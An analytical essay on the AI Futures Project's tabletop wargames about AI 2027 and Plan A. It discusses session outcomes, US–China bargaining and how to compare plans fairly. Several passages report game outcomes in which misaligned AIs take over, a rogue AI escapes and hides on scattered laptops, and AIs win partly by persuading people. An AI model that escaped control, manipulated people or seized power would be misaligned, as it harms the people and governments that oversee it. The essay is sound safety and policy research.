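By July 2026 the project had run about 100 sessions. Most started much as *AI 2027* does and covered about a year in six or seven turns. In about ten, the American and Chinese governments had already agreed in principle to something like Plan A, and the players had to work out the terms and decide whether to go through with it. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that these sessions went "much better on average".

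Some sessions still ended badly. In one, the governments limited the computing power available for AI development but did not make companies publish their research. Few people could work with the AIs, so alignment research made little progress over several years. A new administration then lifted the limits, companies rushed to build superintelligence, and misaligned AIs took over. Kokotajlo thought something like this had happened about twice. In another session, the AIs were aligned, but the US president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping.

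The failure without published research bears on a dispute among the authors. Kokotajlo wanted near-total transparency, while others thought ordinary audits would probably be enough. The session seems to support Kokotajlo, but someone had to decide how much alignment research suffers when fewer people can study the AIs, which is part of what the authors disagree about. The new administration's decision is better evidence, if a player made it. A deal lasting from 2029 to 2040 has to survive at least two presidential elections.

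The better average is also hard to interpret. Unlike in the ordinary sessions, the governments wanted to cooperate and had a particular plan for doing so. They might have done just as well with the same goodwill and a different plan. To find out, the project would need sessions in which the two governments agree to another plan, such as Plan S.

The ordinary sessions give some evidence about whether a plan would be adopted, because nobody assumes that it will be. In a fair number of them, though not most, America and China agreed to shut down their data centres. Often they agreed only after an AI had gone rogue, when it was usually too late. Three or four sessions ended in almost the same position. An international consortium had shut down most data centres and was planning to rebuild slowly, at least one government had a secret project running on smuggled chips, and a rogue AI was hiding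 on scattered laptops. Those sessions ran out of time before anyone could see who would win.

Kokotajlo takes the shutdowns as a sign that governments may suddenly consider radical options, which is reasonable. The shutdowns also suggest that governments may act too late for Plan A, which has to begin before an AI escapes.

Sessions and calculations can complement each other on the question of secret projects. In a comment on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, someone writing for the Plan A team put the chance of a secret project reaching expert-level AI undetected before 2040 at about 10%. That estimate depends on how much progress a project could make with hidden chips, which players can't work out by acting, but they can show whether a government that has just signed a deal would try to cheat. The same comment put the chance of the deal dissolving or seriously weakening by then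 at about 50%, which depends much more on people's decisions.

### A worried America and a worried China

One participant played in two variants of the exercise with opposite results. In the first, the US government was much more competent and more worried about AI than the organisers expect it to be. It led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In the second, called "Optimal China", the Chinese government had these qualities instead, and the other players acted as they normally would. The AIs won easily, partly through persuasion.

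The participant attributed the difference to bargaining power. America has more computing power and more influence abroad, so without a deal it will probably win the race, at some risk of an AI takeover. China therefore has reason to accept almost any American offer that gives it a share of the future. When China proposes the deal, it has little to offer an American government that ignores the risk. In the session, even economic partners such as Brazil were afraid to back China's proposal against the United States.

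Invented numbers make the argument easier to check. Suppose that without a deal America has an 80% chance of winning the race and China 20%, and that whoever wins, there is a 40% chance that AIs then take over. A deal cuts that risk to 10% and gives America 60% of the benefits and China 40%. An American government that understands the danger expects 0.8 × 0.6, or 48% of the benefits, from racing and 0.6 × 0.9, or 54%, from the deal, so it signs. An American government that sees no danger expects 80% from racing and 60% from the deal, so it refuses. China does better with the deal whether or not it is worried, so in this example the outcome depends on what the American government believes.

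China could also offer better terms. If America kept 82% of the benefits, even an unworried American government would gain slightly. A worried Chinese government would expect 0.18 × 0.9, or about 16%, compared with 12% from racing. This fits Kokotajlo's view that China could have played more aggressively. Someone replying to the participant wanted to see China try again and push for a deal early. The session began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time to play more aggressively or seek an early deal.

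A real Chinese government might reject such terms. Mowshowitz cites commentators who think China would accept equality in AI but not a deal that keeps it behind. Under AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, America keeps its lead in computing power but gives up its lead in algorithms, because everyone can read the published research. *Plan A* lists how the Chinese Communist Party would view such a deal as an open question for further work.

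The two results are weak evidence that American leadership makes the difference. If humans win half of all sessions regardless of who leads, the first session will go well and the second badly a quarter of the time. The AI player also drew new goals for each session, and the human players in the China session might have survived an AI with different goals. Some of the players may have changed, and anyone who played twice had learned from the first game. Both variants assumed a competent government, which is one of the hardest things to get. The bargaining argument is more convincing than the results, because readers can check it without relying on either game.

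### How to compare two plans fairly

A session cannot cover the whole of Plan A in much detail. If six or seven turns spanned 2029 to 2040, each would cover about 20 months, and a government could start a secret project, get caught and settle the dispute within one turn. It would be better to test the moments when the plan is most likely to fail.

One such moment comes from a criticism of Plan A by the researcher Tom Davidson. The plan restricts research but lets companies keep building data centres, so progress could become extremely fast if the deal collapsed. The plan relies on each side then destroying the other's new chips, but a government might hesitate if it expected to lose its own in return. Davidson would restrict new data centres and allow more progress in algorithms. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that this was a reasonable alternative, but he prefers Plan A partly because nobody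 can uninvent an algorithm.

Sessions could compare the two plans at the point where the deal starts to break. Every session might begin in 2033, when a new American president wants to let companies build superintelligence and China has to respond. The governments would be equally competent and equally worried under both plans. The amount of computing power would differ, since that is the point of the comparison, but the facilitator would use the same written assumptions about how computing power affects the speed of AI progress.

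The organisers would draw the AI's goals in advance and use each set once with each plan. Kokotajlo says some past games turned out well because the AI player decided that the AIs were aligned after all, so a fair comparison can't leave that decision to the player. Each group would play both plans, with half the groups starting with Plan A and half with Davidson's. People would change roles between games, and each facilitator would run both plans equally often.

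The organisers should also count each session under the plan it began with, even if the players abandon it. Dropping the sessions in which a deal collapsed would remove the worst results of the more fragile plan. The organisers would also need to define success before the first game, perhaps as people still being in control two years later with no world war.

The number of sessions needed to compare two plans depends on how much their outcomes differ. If catastrophe followed in 50% of sessions without a plan and 15% with one, about 27 sessions of each would give a four in five chance of finding a statistically significant difference. With twelve players and four hours per session, that is about 2,600 person-hours, not much more than RAND's single Cold War game took in April 1956. But if catastrophe followed in 25% of sessions with one plan and 15% with another, the organisers would need about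 250 sessions of each. That is about 500 in total, five times as many as the project has ever run. They could learn more from each session by also recording narrower results, such as whether China destroyed the American chips and how long the deal lasted.

The authors worry most that regulators under Plan A will approve a dangerous AI by mistake. An ordinary session is a poor test of this, because the facilitator or the AI player decides whether the AI was dangerous. But organisers could give players acting as regulators several written arguments that a new model is safe, some with a serious flaw planted by specialists. Half the groups would hear only from the company and an auditor. The other half would also hear from a rival company that had read the published research and had a strong incentive to find the flaw. If the groups that heard from the rival caught many more of the flaws without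 rejecting more of the sound arguments, Kokotajlo would have evidence for his side of the dispute over transparency.
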